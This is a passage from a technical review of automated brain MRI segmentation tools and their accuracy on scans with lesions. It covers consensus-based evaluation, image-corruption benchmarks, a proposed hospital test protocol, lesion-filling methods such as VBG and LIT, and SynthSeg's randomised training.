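| FastSurfer | 0 | 0.972 | 0.910 | 3.60 |
| QuickNAT | 0 | 0.939 | 0.921 | 3.16 |
| AssemblyNet | 0 | 0.938 | 0.887 | 3.32 |

Volume similarity is calculated by dividing the absolute difference between two volumes by their sum and subtracting the result from one. This makes errors look somewhat smaller than they are, since a score of 0.97 corresponds to a volume about 6% off. FastSurfer had the most accurate volumes, QuickNAT the best overlap and Hippodeep the smallest border errors. In one example, FastSurfer labelled too little of the head of the hippocampus and too much of the tail, so the errors partly cancelled out in the total volume.

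The tools were not interchangeable. Schell and colleagues compared the tools' volume measurements using the concordance correlation coefficient, which reaches 1 only if two tools give the same volume for every patient. The coefficient ranged from 0.27 to 0.82 across pairs of tools. A clinic that switched tools between two visits could mistake the difference between the tools for a change in the patient.

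Of the 53 missing hippocampi, 37 were on the side of the stroke. Among patients with a stroke in one hemisphere, HippMapp3r, Hippodeep, FastSurfer and AssemblyNet all did significantly worse on that side in volume similarity, Dice and Hausdorff distance. QuickNAT did worse in Dice and Hausdorff distance but kept its volume similarity. Hippodeep and FastSurfer also matched the consensus less well as the stroke got larger, but only on the stroke side. The rank correlations were above 0.2 in absolute value, which Schell and colleagues call moderate. At a correlation of 0.2, lesion size accounts for only about 4% of the variation in rank, so a small stroke does not guarantee a good segmentation.

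Shrinkage of the hippocampus may explain some of the fall in Dice. All six tools measured a smaller hippocampus on the stroke side, which fits earlier evidence that tissue there wastes away after a stroke. The same number of wrong voxels lowers Dice more in a smaller structure. A tool that misses 300 voxels and wrongly adds 300 others scores 0.90 on a hippocampus of 3,000 voxels, but 0.875 on one of 2,400. Shrinkage is less likely to explain the larger Hausdorff distances, because they measure how far the border is misplaced.

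A bigger problem is that the reference is built from the same outputs it is used to test. Schell and colleagues assume that the tools make unrelated errors because their designs and training sets differ. This is doubtful on the stroke side, since none of the six tools was built for brains with strokes and all might make the same error there. STAPLE would then treat that error as correct. The study shows that the tools disagree more beside a stroke, but its scores could understate their true errors there.

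A medical resident also traced the hippocampi of 30 patients by hand, and the consensus matched these tracings with a Dice score of 0.979. That supports the method in general, although Schell and colleagues accept that the consensus may be less accurate on the stroke side.

### Newer versions, tested on other diseases

Schell and colleagues used FastSurfer 1.0.1. In the later *InnerEye-HS*, Schroder, Moggridge and colleagues (2026) tested FastSurfer 2.2.0, FreeSurfer 7.4.1 and their own hippocampus network against manual tracings. The hospital patients were 20 from a memory clinic and 28 with temporal lobe epilepsy. Their diseases shrink the hippocampus but usually leave no large cavity or mass, so the test covers altered anatomy without gross lesions.

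In the memory clinic patients, the average Dice score was 0.79 for FastSurfer, 0.77 for FreeSurfer and 0.85 for InnerEye-HS. FastSurfer scored 0.82 and 0.81 in the two epilepsy groups. Yet across all the test scans, FastSurfer's volumes followed the manual volumes most closely, explaining 84.2% of their variance against 83.6% for InnerEye-HS. FastSurfer could overlap less with the manual segmentations and still follow their volumes most closely because its hippocampi were consistently too large. In 30 research scans from ADNI, they exceeded the manual volumes by 18% to 21% on average, whether the participants were healthy or had dementia.

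Some of that excess may come from differences in how the hippocampus is defined. The clinicians who traced it left out the fimbria, a band of fibres along the hippocampus that other protocols include. Schroder and colleagues warn that Dice penalises any tool built on a different protocol, and give the example of HIPPOSEG, an epilepsy tool that deliberately omits part of the tail. FastSurfer also made clear errors, such as missing part of the head of the hippocampus and including part of the ventricle in one memory clinic patient. To separate differences in definition from errors, a tester can score the tool on lesion-free scans traced with the same protocol and see how much worse it does on patients' scans.

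The best tool in this comparison averaged 0.85 against manual tracing, so the 0.979 for the stroke consensus looks surprisingly high. Another team should repeat the stroke check before anyone relies on its result.

*Evaluating Traditional, Deep Learning and Subfield Methods for Automatically Segmenting the Hippocampus* (2025) compares ten tools, including FastSurfer and SynthSeg, on three datasets with manual labels. Most did well on the public data but made more errors on clinical scans, and those errors varied more. Tools also change faster than researchers can test them. According to *SIAM* (2026), FreeSurfer 8.2.0 includes SuperSynth, a newer network from the SynthSeg team. SynthSeg's scores on patients with lesions may not apply to SuperSynth.

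### Twelve patients with glioma

Himmetoglu and colleagues tested several tools on scans from 12 BraTS patients with brain tumours, whom they had kept out of training. To make the reference segmentations, they ran a two-dimensional U-Net trained on healthy scans from the Human Connectome Project. A professional labelling company whose staff included neuroradiologists then corrected the network's output.

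One of the tested networks learned anatomy only from lesion-free scans. The full method trains this network further on tumours, with an adjustment for each patient. The table gives the Dice scores for healthy tissue, with SynthSeg and the version of SAMSEG without a lesion model for comparison.

| Structure | Network trained on lesion-free scans | Full method | SynthSeg | SAMSEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
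| Grey matter | 0.880 | 0.889 | 0.819 | 0.820 |
| White matter | 0.924 | 0.925 | 0.892 | 0.880 |
| Basal ganglia | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.673 |
| Ventricles | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.368 |
| Cerebellum | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.947 | 0.920 |
| Brainstem | 0.839 | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.797 |

These averages cover 10 patients, because another tool in the comparison failed on the other two. In a separate evaluation that included the tumour label and all 12 patients, the grey matter score was 0.873 with the lesion-free network and 0.882 with the full method.

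A network that has never seen a tumour scores only 0.009 lower on grey matter, on average, than the full method, which was designed for tumours. With ten patients and a standard deviation of 0.029, the full method's average is uncertain by about 0.02 in either direction. A patient-by-patient comparison could be more precise, but these averages alone don't show that the full method is better. They do show that SAMSEG, which could not adapt to the patients' enlarged ventricles, failed badly.

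The scoring also made the task easier. Before scoring healthy tissue, Himmetoglu and colleagues copied the true tumour voxels over each tool's output. This is reasonable for judging the tissue around a tumour, since SynthSeg and SAMSEG have no tumour label. But it can hide errors in volume. If a tool correctly labels all 400 cm³ of a patient's white matter but also labels 40 cm³ of tumour as white matter, its white matter volume is 10% too large, yet it scores a perfect 1 after the copying. A hospital that runs the tool without a tumour outline would get the uncorrected volume.

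The reference also favours any tool that makes the same errors the correctors left in the U-Net's draft. The U-Net that made the draft and the networks of Himmetoglu and colleagues were all trained on Human Connectome Project scans, so they may place some borders similarly. SynthSeg's lower grey matter score could partly reflect different borders throughout the brain, including far from the tumour. This bias has less effect on the comparison between the lesion-free network and the full method because they share most of their training.

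### How an average hides a local error

The difference may also be small because scores are averaged over large structures. In the example images from Himmetoglu and colleagues, the lesion-free network was visibly less accurate around the tumours than elsewhere, and such averages hide these errors. A separate score for the zone beside the lesion shows them.

Suppose a structure has 10,000 voxels, of which 1,000 lie in a zone beside a lesion. A network misses 600 voxels, all of them in that zone, and adds none by mistake. The Dice scores for the whole structure and for the zone are

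$$\text{Dice}_{\text{whole}} = \frac{2 \times 9{,}400}{10{,}000 + 9{,}400} \approx 0.97$$

$$\text{Dice}_{\text{zone}} = \frac{2 \times 400}{1{,}000 + 400} \approx 0.57$$

The network missed 60% of the structure's voxels in the zone beside the lesion, but its overall score would look excellent in any of the studies above. If the 600 missed voxels were spread evenly through the structure, the overall score would be the same and the zone would also score 0.97. That second segmentation would be far more useful to a surgeon planning a route past a tumour.

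The zone score depends on the zone's width. If the zone were twice as large and contained 2,000 of the structure's voxels, the same error would give a score of 0.82. Testers should therefore choose the width before they see the results, and report the number of missed and added voxels along with Dice.

### Corrupting scans by degrees

Hospital scans also differ from research scans in noise, contrast and patient movement, and a test should measure these effects separately from those of lesions. *ROOD-MRI* (Boone, Biparva and colleagues, 2022) provides software for this. It applies 11 changes to clean test scans, including noise, blurring, altered contrast, lower resolution, movement artefacts and smooth warping, each at five levels of severity. When a change moves or reshapes the anatomy, the software transforms the reference labels to match.

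For each change $T$, the software computes the average loss of Dice relative to the clean scans:

$$\text{Degradation}_T = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} w_s\,(D_{\text{clean}} - D_{T,s})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} w_s}, \qquad w_s = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^s$$

Here $D_{T,s}$ is the mean Dice score at severity $s$. The weights make mild changes count more, on the assumption that they are more common in practice. If Dice falls by 0.01, 0.06, 0.16, 0.31 and 0.46 at the five levels, the weighted loss is 0.12, while the plain average is 0.20. The weighted loss is convenient for ranking networks, but the five separate losses show at which severity a network fails.

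Accuracy can drop suddenly. Boone and colleagues trained U-Nets to label the hippocampus, the ventricles or white matter lesions. When the noise rose from the first level to the second, mean Dice at least halved on all three tasks. Over all five levels, noise lowered the hippocampus network's Dice by 0.38, while smooth warping lowered it by only 0.01. Movement that was hard to see without the clean scan for comparison could also greatly reduce accuracy. In one patient, it reduced the ventricle score of a network trained on 32-voxel patches from 0.93 to 0.46, while the score of a network trained on 96-voxel patches fell only from 0.96 to 0.88.

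Some changes to the scans made the networks label structures where there were none. On blurred scans, for example, the ventricle network labelled air-filled sinuses as ventricles. Boone and colleagues warn that such errors can leave the total volume within the normal range, so a check on volume alone would miss them.

Training on corrupted scans reduced the average loss from 0.12 to 0.03 for the hippocampus. The reduction was proportionally smaller for white matter lesions, from 0.18 to 0.08. In the noise experiments, this training generally protected a network only up to the severity of noise included in its training. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor which changes were included in training and how severe they were.

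Boone and colleagues chose ROOD-MRI's severity levels from experience and by looking at many images, so level 3 does not correspond to a measured share of hospital scans. More importantly, none of the 11 changes adds a lesion, and even smooth warping only moves intact tissue, so a good score does not show that a network is reliable on scans with strokes or tumours.

### A test protocol

A hospital can combine these methods into its own test. It should first fix the tool's version, settings and preprocessing, and decide how large an error would change a clinical decision. It then needs scans from its own patients, grouped by lesion type and size: small and large strokes, tumours that displace tissue, surgical cavities, and plaques. It should count scans on which the tool crashes as failures, because excluding them would make the tool look safer than it is.

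Someone then outlines each lesion and divides the brain into the lesion, the tissue near it, and the tissue far from it. A distance of 10 mm from the lesion is a reasonable starting point for the border between near and far.

| Zone | Reference | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the lesion | The lesion outline | Which labels the tool gives, and how much volume they add to each structure |
| Beside the lesion | Manual tracing of this zone only | Dice, border distance, and missed and added voxels for each structure |
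| Far from the lesion | Healthy scans with and without an added lesion | Change in labels and volumes when the lesion appears |

Tracing only the zone beside the lesion takes much less work than tracing the whole brain. The expert should trace it from scratch rather than by correcting the tool's output. Scans of similar patients without lesions, traced by the same rules, show how much error the tool makes when there is no lesion.

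The results for each group should include the worst cases as well as the average. The number of scans limits what these results can show. A tool that fails on one scan in ten has a 4% chance of segmenting 30 scans without a failure. Good results on 30 patients with small strokes also don't show how well the tool works on large tumours.

The last step is to repeat the test with increasing levels of image corruption, on scans with and without lesions. Suppose Dice in the zone beside the lesion is 0.90 without a lesion or added noise, 0.86 with noise alone, 0.80 with a lesion alone and 0.62 with both. The separate losses add up to 0.14, but the combination lowers Dice by 0.28. A tool with these results might pass one test on noisy scans of volunteers and another on clean scans of patients, and still fail on a restless patient with a stroke. The tester can also insert the lesion at five sizes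 or five levels of brightness to find the point at which the segmentation stops being usable.

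## Filling the lesion with healthy-looking tissue before segmentation

If lesions cause errors in a segmentation tool's labels, a hospital can edit the scan without changing the network. Lesion filling, also called inpainting, replaces the damaged area with simulated healthy tissue, so the scan resembles those the network was trained on.

Someone outlines the lesion to make a mask, which marks every voxel as inside or outside. Software replaces the voxels inside the mask with healthy-looking tissue, and the network trained on healthy subjects labels the filled scan. The software then overwrites the labels inside the mask with a lesion label, because those labels describe healthy tissue that the patient does not have.

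The lesion mask is itself a segmentation. An expert can draw it by hand, but this takes time. *Tracking the Corticospinal Tract in Patients With High-Grade Glioma* used a majority vote of eight tumour-segmentation programs instead. The software needed four types of scan, which a hospital may not have for every patient.

### What goes into the hole

Multiple sclerosis lesions lie mostly in white matter, so the first filling methods for the disease gave lesion voxels intensities sampled from healthy white matter. Zhang and colleagues point out that this requires a tissue map, which can be unreliable in these patients. Later methods fill the lesion from the edge inwards by averaging small patches of similar-looking tissue. Neither approach can rebuild the folds of cortex that a large stroke has destroyed.

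Folds missing from a damaged hemisphere can be filled in with a copy from the opposite one. *Comparison of brain normalization software and lesion compensation techniques* describes this method for people who had a stroke around birth. In nine patients with damage on one side, the researchers copied the matching area from the healthy hemisphere, flipped it and inserted it in the damaged area. Two patients had damage on both sides, so the researchers copied the replacement tissue from a standard template brain.

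Virtual Brain Grafting (VBG), which Himmetoglu and colleagues included in their glioma comparison, automates this kind of repair. It warps the patient's brain to a template while ignoring the lesion, then builds a donor brain that matches the patient's shape and tissue brightness. It replaces the lesion with the matching part of the donor brain and softens the edge. VBG has separate modes for damage on one side of the brain and on both sides. Large lesions can disturb the warping, which makes the graft less accurate.

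Diffusion models generate new tissue instead of copying it. During training, software adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a clean scan $x_0$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ rises, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, until only noise remains. A network learns to predict the noise in $x_t$. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

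A technique called RePaint adapts this to filling. After each step, it combines two images using the mask $m$, which is 1 inside the lesion and 0 outside:

$$x_{t-1} = (1-m)\odot x_{t-1}^{\text{known}} + m\odot x_{t-1}^{\text{generated}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means voxel-by-voxel multiplication. Outside the mask, the image is the patient's scan with the noise level for that step, and inside the mask it is what the network has generated so far. Each step restores the real surroundings, so the new tissue tends to continue them. The lesion's brightness has no influence on the new tissue if the mask covers the lesion.

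Uhr and colleagues compared RePaint with a model they trained specifically to fill holes. The specialised model reproduced hidden healthy tissue more accurately and processed a batch in 45 seconds, compared with 350 seconds for RePaint. Training on random circular holes worked better than training on holes shaped like real plaques, and an even mixture of the two worked best.

A more realistic fill does not necessarily lead to better labels. Zhang and colleagues compared four filling methods on a simulated brain with severe multiple sclerosis, for which they had a lesion-free version. Two diffusion methods came closest to the true tissue, ahead of patch averaging and white matter sampling. They then filled the scans of 15 real patients and aligned each brain, with its labels, to a lesion-free brain. Regional Dice scores did not differ significantly between their own diffusion method and the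 other three. A two-minute fill with white matter intensities may therefore be good enough for plaques.

### FastSurfer-LIT

FastSurfer-LIT combines FastSurfer with a diffusion model, the Lesion Inpainting Tool (LIT). Its developers trained LIT on 1,315 scans without large lesions, at resolutions from 0.7 to 1 mm. A fully three-dimensional network would need too much memory, so LIT works on seven slices at a time in three directions, as FastSurfer does. It switches direction from step to step and also shifts the slices, which gradually brings in information from more of the brain. LIT leaves voxels outside the mask unchanged.

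FastSurfer then labels the filled scan and reconstructs the cortical surfaces. The software restores the lesion label in the volume and marks the affected points on the surfaces, so a study of many patients can leave out only the damaged part of each brain.

*FastSurfer-LIT* used 158 simulated tumours, 58 to compare versions of LIT during development and 100 for the final test. On the 58 development cases, the finished version improved average Dice only from 0.948 to 0.949 over the simplest diffusion model. FastSurfer gives identical labels on slices the lesion does not affect, so a whole-brain average hides most of the difference.

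For the final test, the developers also added plaques to 39 healthy scans, using lesion outlines from real patients. They compared LIT with VBG, SynthSR (a network that converts scans of many types into standard T1-weighted images and removes lesions without a mask) and no filling. The table gives the average 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance in millimetres for scans with 1 mm voxels, where lower is better.

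| Simulated lesions | Segmentation tool | No filling | SynthSR | VBG | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | FastSurfer | 2.16 | not tested | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| Tumours | FreeSurfer | 3.27 | 4.47 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Plaques | FastSurfer | 0.85 | not tested | 2.42 | 0.61 |
| Plaques | FreeSurfer | 1.25 | 3.02 | 1.28 | 1.14 |

LIT improved the results with both segmentation tools. VBG was nearly as good on tumours with FreeSurfer, but with FastSurfer it was worse than no filling. The benefit of filling therefore depends on which filling and segmentation tools are combined. For plaques, LIT improved FastSurfer's borders by only about a quarter of a millimetre.

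The reference labels came from the same segmentation tool, run on the original healthy scan, so the distances leave out the tool's usual errors.

In the blinded rating of 100 hospital cases, which covered 14 kinds of tumour and surgical cavity, the expert compared LIT with VBG, using FastSurfer for 50 cases and FreeSurfer for the other 50. With FastSurfer, the expert preferred LIT in 38 cases and VBG in 3, and could not choose in the other 9. With FreeSurfer, the expert preferred LIT in 91% of the cases in which they could choose.

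The two methods gave very different labels in about half the cases. In these 27 difficult cases, VBG followed by FastSurfer failed in 10 and LIT in none. In the 23 randomly chosen cases, which are a better guide to ordinary patients, VBG failed in four and LIT in one, a difference that is not statistically significant. The expert did not compare either method with unfilled scans, so the ratings show that LIT is better than VBG, but not that hospitals should fill lesions before segmentation.

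The last test used scans of people with epilepsy taken before and after temporal lobe surgery. The paper lists 15 pairs of scans but reports the comparison for 14 patients. The developers assumed that the operation would not change cortical thickness elsewhere, so measurements from the two scans should agree. They filled only the scan taken after surgery and calculated the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the measurements match perfectly.

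Agreement was generally higher with LIT than with VBG. With FreeSurfer, the coefficient was close to 1 in several regions after LIT but below 0.3 over large areas after VBG. This is useful evidence from real anatomy, although some of the disagreement may reflect changes in the cortex after the operation. The comparison again did not include unfilled scans taken after surgery.

### Why filling made FastSurfer worse after head injury

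*FastSurfer parcellation accuracy after lesion filling in moderate-to-severe traumatic brain injury* seems to contradict these results. The average Dice score was 0.93 on unfilled scans and 0.81 after filling, although the researchers had expected VBG to help FastSurfer label the cortex. Regional volumes were 0.4% too small without filling and 9% too small with it.

The researchers started with 14 patients and matched each to ten healthy people. They warped the healthy brains to the shape of the patient's brain, then inserted the patient's lesion into each one. This gave 140 sets, each with a lesion-free, a lesioned and a VBG-filled scan. They used FastSurfer's labels on the lesion-free scan as the reference.

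VBG itself is the most likely cause of the poor result. It changed the brightness and texture of the whole scan, including healthy tissue. The researchers rescaled the filled scans to reduce the difference, but they suspect the remaining difference still shifted the borders of the cortex. Dice scores tended to be lower for filled scans whose intensities differed more from those of the lesion-free scan (rank correlation −0.81).

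A small shift can produce such a score because the cortex is only about 2.5 mm thick. If FastSurfer only trimmed 9% from each region, Dice would still be 0.95. But if it shifted a 2.5 mm layer by 0.5 mm (half a voxel) across its thickness, the overlap would fall to 80% and Dice to 0.80. A modest change in brightness across the whole scan could therefore harm the segmentation more than a lesion that affects a few regions.

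The simulated lesions were also fairly easy for FastSurfer. The patients had been injured more than six months earlier, so their lesions were mostly scars and areas of lost tissue, without the swelling of a fresh injury or the pressure of a tumour. Most were smaller than 25 cm³. In the unfilled scans, accuracy was lower for larger lesions, with a rank correlation of −0.56 between volume and Dice. After filling, accuracy was not significantly related to lesion volume. VBG may therefore have removed some of the error from large lesions while adding its own error to every scan.

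Registration, which warps one brain to match another, also made the test easier. If an unusual brain shape caused FastSurfer to misplace a label, FastSurfer could make the same error on the lesion-free scan, and the error would become part of the reference. The simulated tumours in *FastSurfer-LIT* tested this better because the reference labels came from the brain before the deformation.

The researchers also excluded some of the hardest cases. They could not properly simulate two patients' lesions, which left 120 sets. FastSurfer then failed twice on six unfilled scans, all with the largest lesion (164 cm³ in the original patient), but eventually completed every filled version. The researchers removed the six affected sets and two statistical outliers, leaving 112.

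The six failures are evidence for filling, but they don't account for the difference in the averages. Even if each failed scan were given a Dice score of 0 and its filled version a score of 1, the averages would be about 0.88 without filling and 0.82 with it. For a patient with a very large lesion, though, whether the software finishes matters more than the average.

Finally, the researchers measured Dice only outside the lesion mask and averaged it over 62 regions of the cortex. Measuring outside the mask is sensible, since labels inside it describe tissue the patient doesn't have. But averaging over so many regions gives little weight to improvements beside the lesion. In the example images, labels near large lesions looked more accurate after filling.

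Both papers found that FastSurfer did worse after VBG than without filling, so they agree more than their main results suggest. The trauma study is good evidence against combining VBG with FastSurfer for small, old injuries. It did not test LIT, which leaves voxels outside the mask unchanged and so avoids the most likely cause of the problem.

### Reconstructing healthy anatomy without a mask

Drawing masks is slow, so some researchers have trained networks to find and replace the damage in one step. *Unraveling Normal Anatomy via Fluid-Driven Anomaly Randomization* (Liu, Lawry Aguila and Iglesias, 2025) describes a network called UNA. It takes a CT scan or one of several types of MRI scan and produces a T1-weighted image of how the brain might look without disease.

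UNA learned from real scans and from healthy anatomy with artificial damage. To make the damage varied, the researchers took the outline of a real stroke or a random shape and changed it with an equation from fluid dynamics:

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial t} = -\mathbf{V}\cdot\nabla P + \nabla\cdot(D\nabla P)$$

Here $P$ is the probability of damage at each point, $\mathbf{V}$ is a random flow that bends the shape, and $D$ controls how far the damage spreads. Limits at the edges keep the damage inside the brain. The equation produces many shapes from one outline, but it does not model how a stroke develops. The researchers then darkened or brightened the damaged area to imitate different types of scan.

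UNA also receives a mirrored copy of the scan, aligned with the original, so it can use healthy tissue from the opposite side of the brain. When the damage was artificial, training compared the whole output with the healthy original. For real patients, nobody knows what the damaged area looked like before, so this comparison covered only the healthy tissue. Another training term rewarded reconstructions that resembled the opposite side and differed from the lesion.

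The main test used 1,000 healthy images with simulated damage. Liu and colleagues measured structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and equals 1 for identical images. On T1-weighted scans, UNA scored 0.981 over the whole brain and SynthSR scored 0.823. On CT, UNA scored 0.883.

These scores don't show that a segmentation network would give better labels. The test measured only image similarity, and a reconstruction can look very similar while shifting the border of the cortex by half a voxel. The simulated damage did not push any tissue out of place. It also came from the same generator used to train UNA, which gave UNA an advantage over its competitors.

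On some real strokes, where the damage completely hid the anatomy beneath it, UNA overcorrected and made the reconstructed tissue too different from the lesion. UNA also regenerates the whole image, so it can alter healthy tissue that LIT would leave untouched. A hospital would still need a lesion mask afterwards to know which parts of the result are invented.

### When filling is worth doing

Filling is most useful when a large lesion makes the segmentation software crash or produce obvious errors. In a test on 15 patient scans, FreeSurfer failed on four without filling but completed all 15 when LIT filled the lesions first. FastSurfer completed all 15 without filling, so a hospital that uses it has less to gain in reliability. Results on simulated tumours suggest that LIT would still improve the borders FastSurfer draws.

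Filling a tumour leaves displaced structures where they are. It may help to estimate the brain's original shape first, as in *Modeling and Reversing Brain Lesions Using Diffusion Models*, but researchers need to test that approach on many more patients.

For plaques, the benefit depends mainly on the segmentation tool, as the thickness measurements by Uhr and colleagues show. They reported the average distance of the two measurements from their midpoint, which is half the difference between them, so the table doubles their figures to show the full change.

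| Tool | Change in average cortical thickness after filling |
|---|---|
| ANTs | 2.62% |
| ANTsPyNet | 1.04% |
| FreeSurfer | 1.02% |
| FastSurfer | 0.28% |
| DL+DiReCT | 0.10% |

For a cortex 2.5 mm thick, filling would change the measured thickness by about 0.026 mm with FreeSurfer and 0.007 mm with FastSurfer. Three of the tools, ANTsPyNet, FastSurfer and DL+DiReCT, use deep learning, but that alone doesn't guarantee a small change. Uhr and colleagues suggest that newer tools may eventually make filling unnecessary for multiple sclerosis, but call for a larger study first.

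A hospital using FastSurfer could reasonably leave plaques and small, old injuries unfilled. The trauma study tentatively suggests this for samples with lesions below 20 cm³, as long as someone checks the labels carefully. For larger lesions, the hospital could run FastSurfer with and without LIT and compare the labels beside the lesion with an expert's tracing. If it uses VBG, it should also process its healthy comparison scans with VBG, because otherwise a shift in brightness could be mistaken for disease.

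### What an inaccurate mask does

A mask that is too small leaves part of the lesion in the scan. The diffusion model treats that remnant as healthy surrounding tissue and tends to extend it into the filled area. *FastSurfer-LIT* warns that the uncovered part of a cavity may grow in this way, and recommends enlarging the mask in such cases. Uhr and colleagues saw rims around incompletely covered plaques. Enlarging the masks by one pixel, but only within white matter, removed most of the rims.

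Enlarging a mask means that filling also replaces tissue around the lesion, and the proportion is larger for small lesions. For a round plaque with a radius of 3 mm, adding 1 mm all round increases the volume by a factor of $(4/3)^3$, or about 2.4, so more than half of the filled volume is outside the original outline. For a cavity with a radius of 15 mm, the same margin adds only 21%. Replacing this extra tissue may not matter in uniform white matter, but beside the hippocampus it can hide tissue that a doctor wanted to measure.

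A misplaced mask both leaves the lesion visible and replaces healthy tissue. Someone should check the mask on the original scan before filling, because a convincing filled image is poor evidence that the mask was right.

### Invented tissue is not a measurement

If a surgeon removes 2 cm³ of a 3.5 cm³ hippocampus, LIT might fill in the missing part so well that FastSurfer measures 3.5 cm³ again. Software that compares this volume with those of healthy people would then classify the hippocampus as normal, although more than half of it is gone.

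Restoring the lesion label reduces the measured volume to 1.5 cm³, which is correct if the mask matches the cavity. With a tumour or swelling, this figure can be too low, because some of the hippocampus may survive inside the mask. The report should then state that the lesion covers part of the hippocampus, and give the visible volume separately without comparing it with healthy volumes.

*Negative impact of hippocampal radiotherapy dose on memory function* is an example of careful use of filling. The researchers used VBG to fill tumours, swelling and surgical cavities so that another program could align an atlas with each brain. They then excluded the labels that covered invented tissue before calculating the radiation dose to the hippocampus.

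Invented tissue can also influence the labels of real tissue next to it. A hospital can check for this by filling the same lesion several times with a diffusion model, starting from different random noise each time. Labels outside the mask that change from one fill to the next depend partly on the invented tissue, and the hospital should not rely on them.

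## Training and adapting networks for new contrasts and for lesions

Lesion filling changes the scan. Developers can instead change the network, by training it on more varied images or adjusting its weights for each patient. These methods have largely solved the problem of differences in acquisition contrast. Lesions are harder because a network can learn about damaged or displaced tissue only if its training includes something similar.

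### How SynthSeg makes its training images

SynthSeg's training uses no real scans. It relies on domain randomisation, in which software generates every training image from a label map and draws the contrast, resolution and artefacts at random, with no attempt at realism. Billot and colleagues generate a new image at each training step:

1. The software picks one of the 1,020 label maps and deforms it. It rotates, stretches, shears and shifts the whole map, then applies a smooth random warp that cannot tear or fold the anatomy.
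2. For every label, it draws a mean brightness between 0 and 255 and a standard deviation between 0 and 35. It then gives each voxel a random brightness from its label's bell curve.
3. It multiplies the image by a smooth random field. This imitates the bias field, the gradual change in brightness that a scanner can produce across a scan.
4. It rescales the image to between 0 and 1 and raises every value to a random power, which makes the mid-tones lighter or darker.
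5. It chooses a slicing direction, slice spacing and slice thickness, blurs the image to match the thickness, samples it at the chosen spacing and interpolates the result back to 1 mm.
6. The network labels this image, and the software compares its output with the deformed label map from step 1.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$G(x) = \left(\mu_{L(x)} + \sigma_{L(x)}\,\varepsilon(x)\right)e^{B(x)}$$

where $L(x)$ is the label at voxel $x$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation drawn for that label, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $B$ is a smooth random field. For one label $k$, the training loss is

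$$\ell_k = 1 - \frac{2\sum_x p_k(x)\,t_k(x)}{\sum_x \left(p_k(x)^2 + t_k(x)^2\right)}$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the network's probability for the label, and $t_k(x)$ is 1 where the label map contains it and 0 elsewhere. The fraction is a "soft" Dice score, which uses probabilities instead of hard labels. Training takes 300,000 steps, or about a week on one graphics processor.

The software makes each image from its labels, so the two match exactly. A random error in a FreeSurfer label map does little harm, because the image contains the same odd border. Systematic errors, however, carry over to the trained network. *SIAM* gives the example of the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, which FreeSurfer always extends into part of the neighbouring claustrum. Networks trained on synthetic images made from FreeSurfer's maps do the same.

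### Why contrast stops mattering

In one synthetic image, white matter might have a mean brightness of 40 and grey matter 190. In the next, the means might be 210 and 60. White matter is brighter than grey matter only half the time, so a network that relied on white matter being brighter would do badly in training. Shape, position and the borders between structures are more reliable, because they come from the label map and stay the same whatever brightnesses the software draws.

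The mean brightnesses of any two labels have about an 8% chance of falling within 10 units of each other. When this happens to neighboring labels, the border between them nearly vanishes, and the network must place it from the surrounding anatomy. A real T2-weighted or FLAIR scan is another combination of brightnesses, and often an easier one to segment.

The synthetic training images have to vary widely. When Billot and colleagues made them more realistic by restricting them to the contrast and resolution of each test dataset, average Dice fell by 0.026. Drawing the mean intensities from 10 to 240 instead of 0 to 255 made almost no difference, but drawing them from 50 to 200 and also narrowing the range of standard deviations lowered Dice by 0.021.

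SynthSeg scored 0.88 on T1-weighted scans with manual labels, compared with 0.91 for networks trained on real scans from the same collection. It scored about 0.78 on FLAIR scans with slices 5 mm apart, compared with 0.64 for SAMSEG, which also adapts to contrast. Thick slices contain many voxels that mix several tissues, and SAMSEG does not model these voxels.

### What healthy label maps leave out

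Domain randomisation varies brightness freely, but it varies anatomy only within the limits of the label maps and the warps. A warp that cannot tear or fold the brain preserves every structure and its neighbours. Such a warp can bend the midline or enlarge a ventricle, but it cannot remove half a temporal lobe or open a cavity between the ventricle and the surface of the brain.

The generator also cannot produce tissue that has no label. It draws the brightness of all the white matter in an image from one normal distribution, so a tumour-sized region of a different brightness never appears inside it. Billot and colleagues state that the training maps must include every tissue present in the test scans. When they applied their method to the heart, they created the missing labels by grouping voxels of similar brightness in the training scans. This approach does not work for tumours if the training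 scans show healthy brains, because those scans have no tumour voxels to group.

Their experiments show how much the contents of the maps matter. Adding the 1,000 automated maps to a training set of 20 manual ones raised Dice by 0.047 among the 30 people in ADNI with the largest ventricles for their head size. Removing the artificial white matter lesions from training lowered Dice by 0.039 on average, mainly in the two datasets of older people, who often have such lesions. More variety in brightness could not make up for leaving out the extra maps or the lesions.

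### Recent evidence on contrast

*Fast Anatomy-Aware Diffeomorphic Augmentation for Brain MRI* (Hossain, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of contrast from that of anatomy unusually well. The researchers trained two networks from one person's labelled brain, using a deformation method called BrainAug to create variety. One network learned from deformed copies of that person's real T1-weighted scan, and the other from synthetic images with random contrast. They tested both on T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR scans of the same 330 people, so differences between the columns below come from the type of scan, not the patients.

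| Training images | Dice on T1-weighted | Dice on T2-weighted | Dice on FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformed copies of a real T1-weighted scan | 0.944 | 0.084 | 0.397 |
| Synthetic images | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.835 |

A score of 0.084 means that the network's labels on T2-weighted scans were useless. Training on synthetic images prevented this failure but lowered Dice by 0.093 on the familiar sequence. Synthetic training is therefore more useful for a hospital with mixed protocols, while one that always acquires good 1 mm T1-weighted scans may do better with a network trained on real scans.

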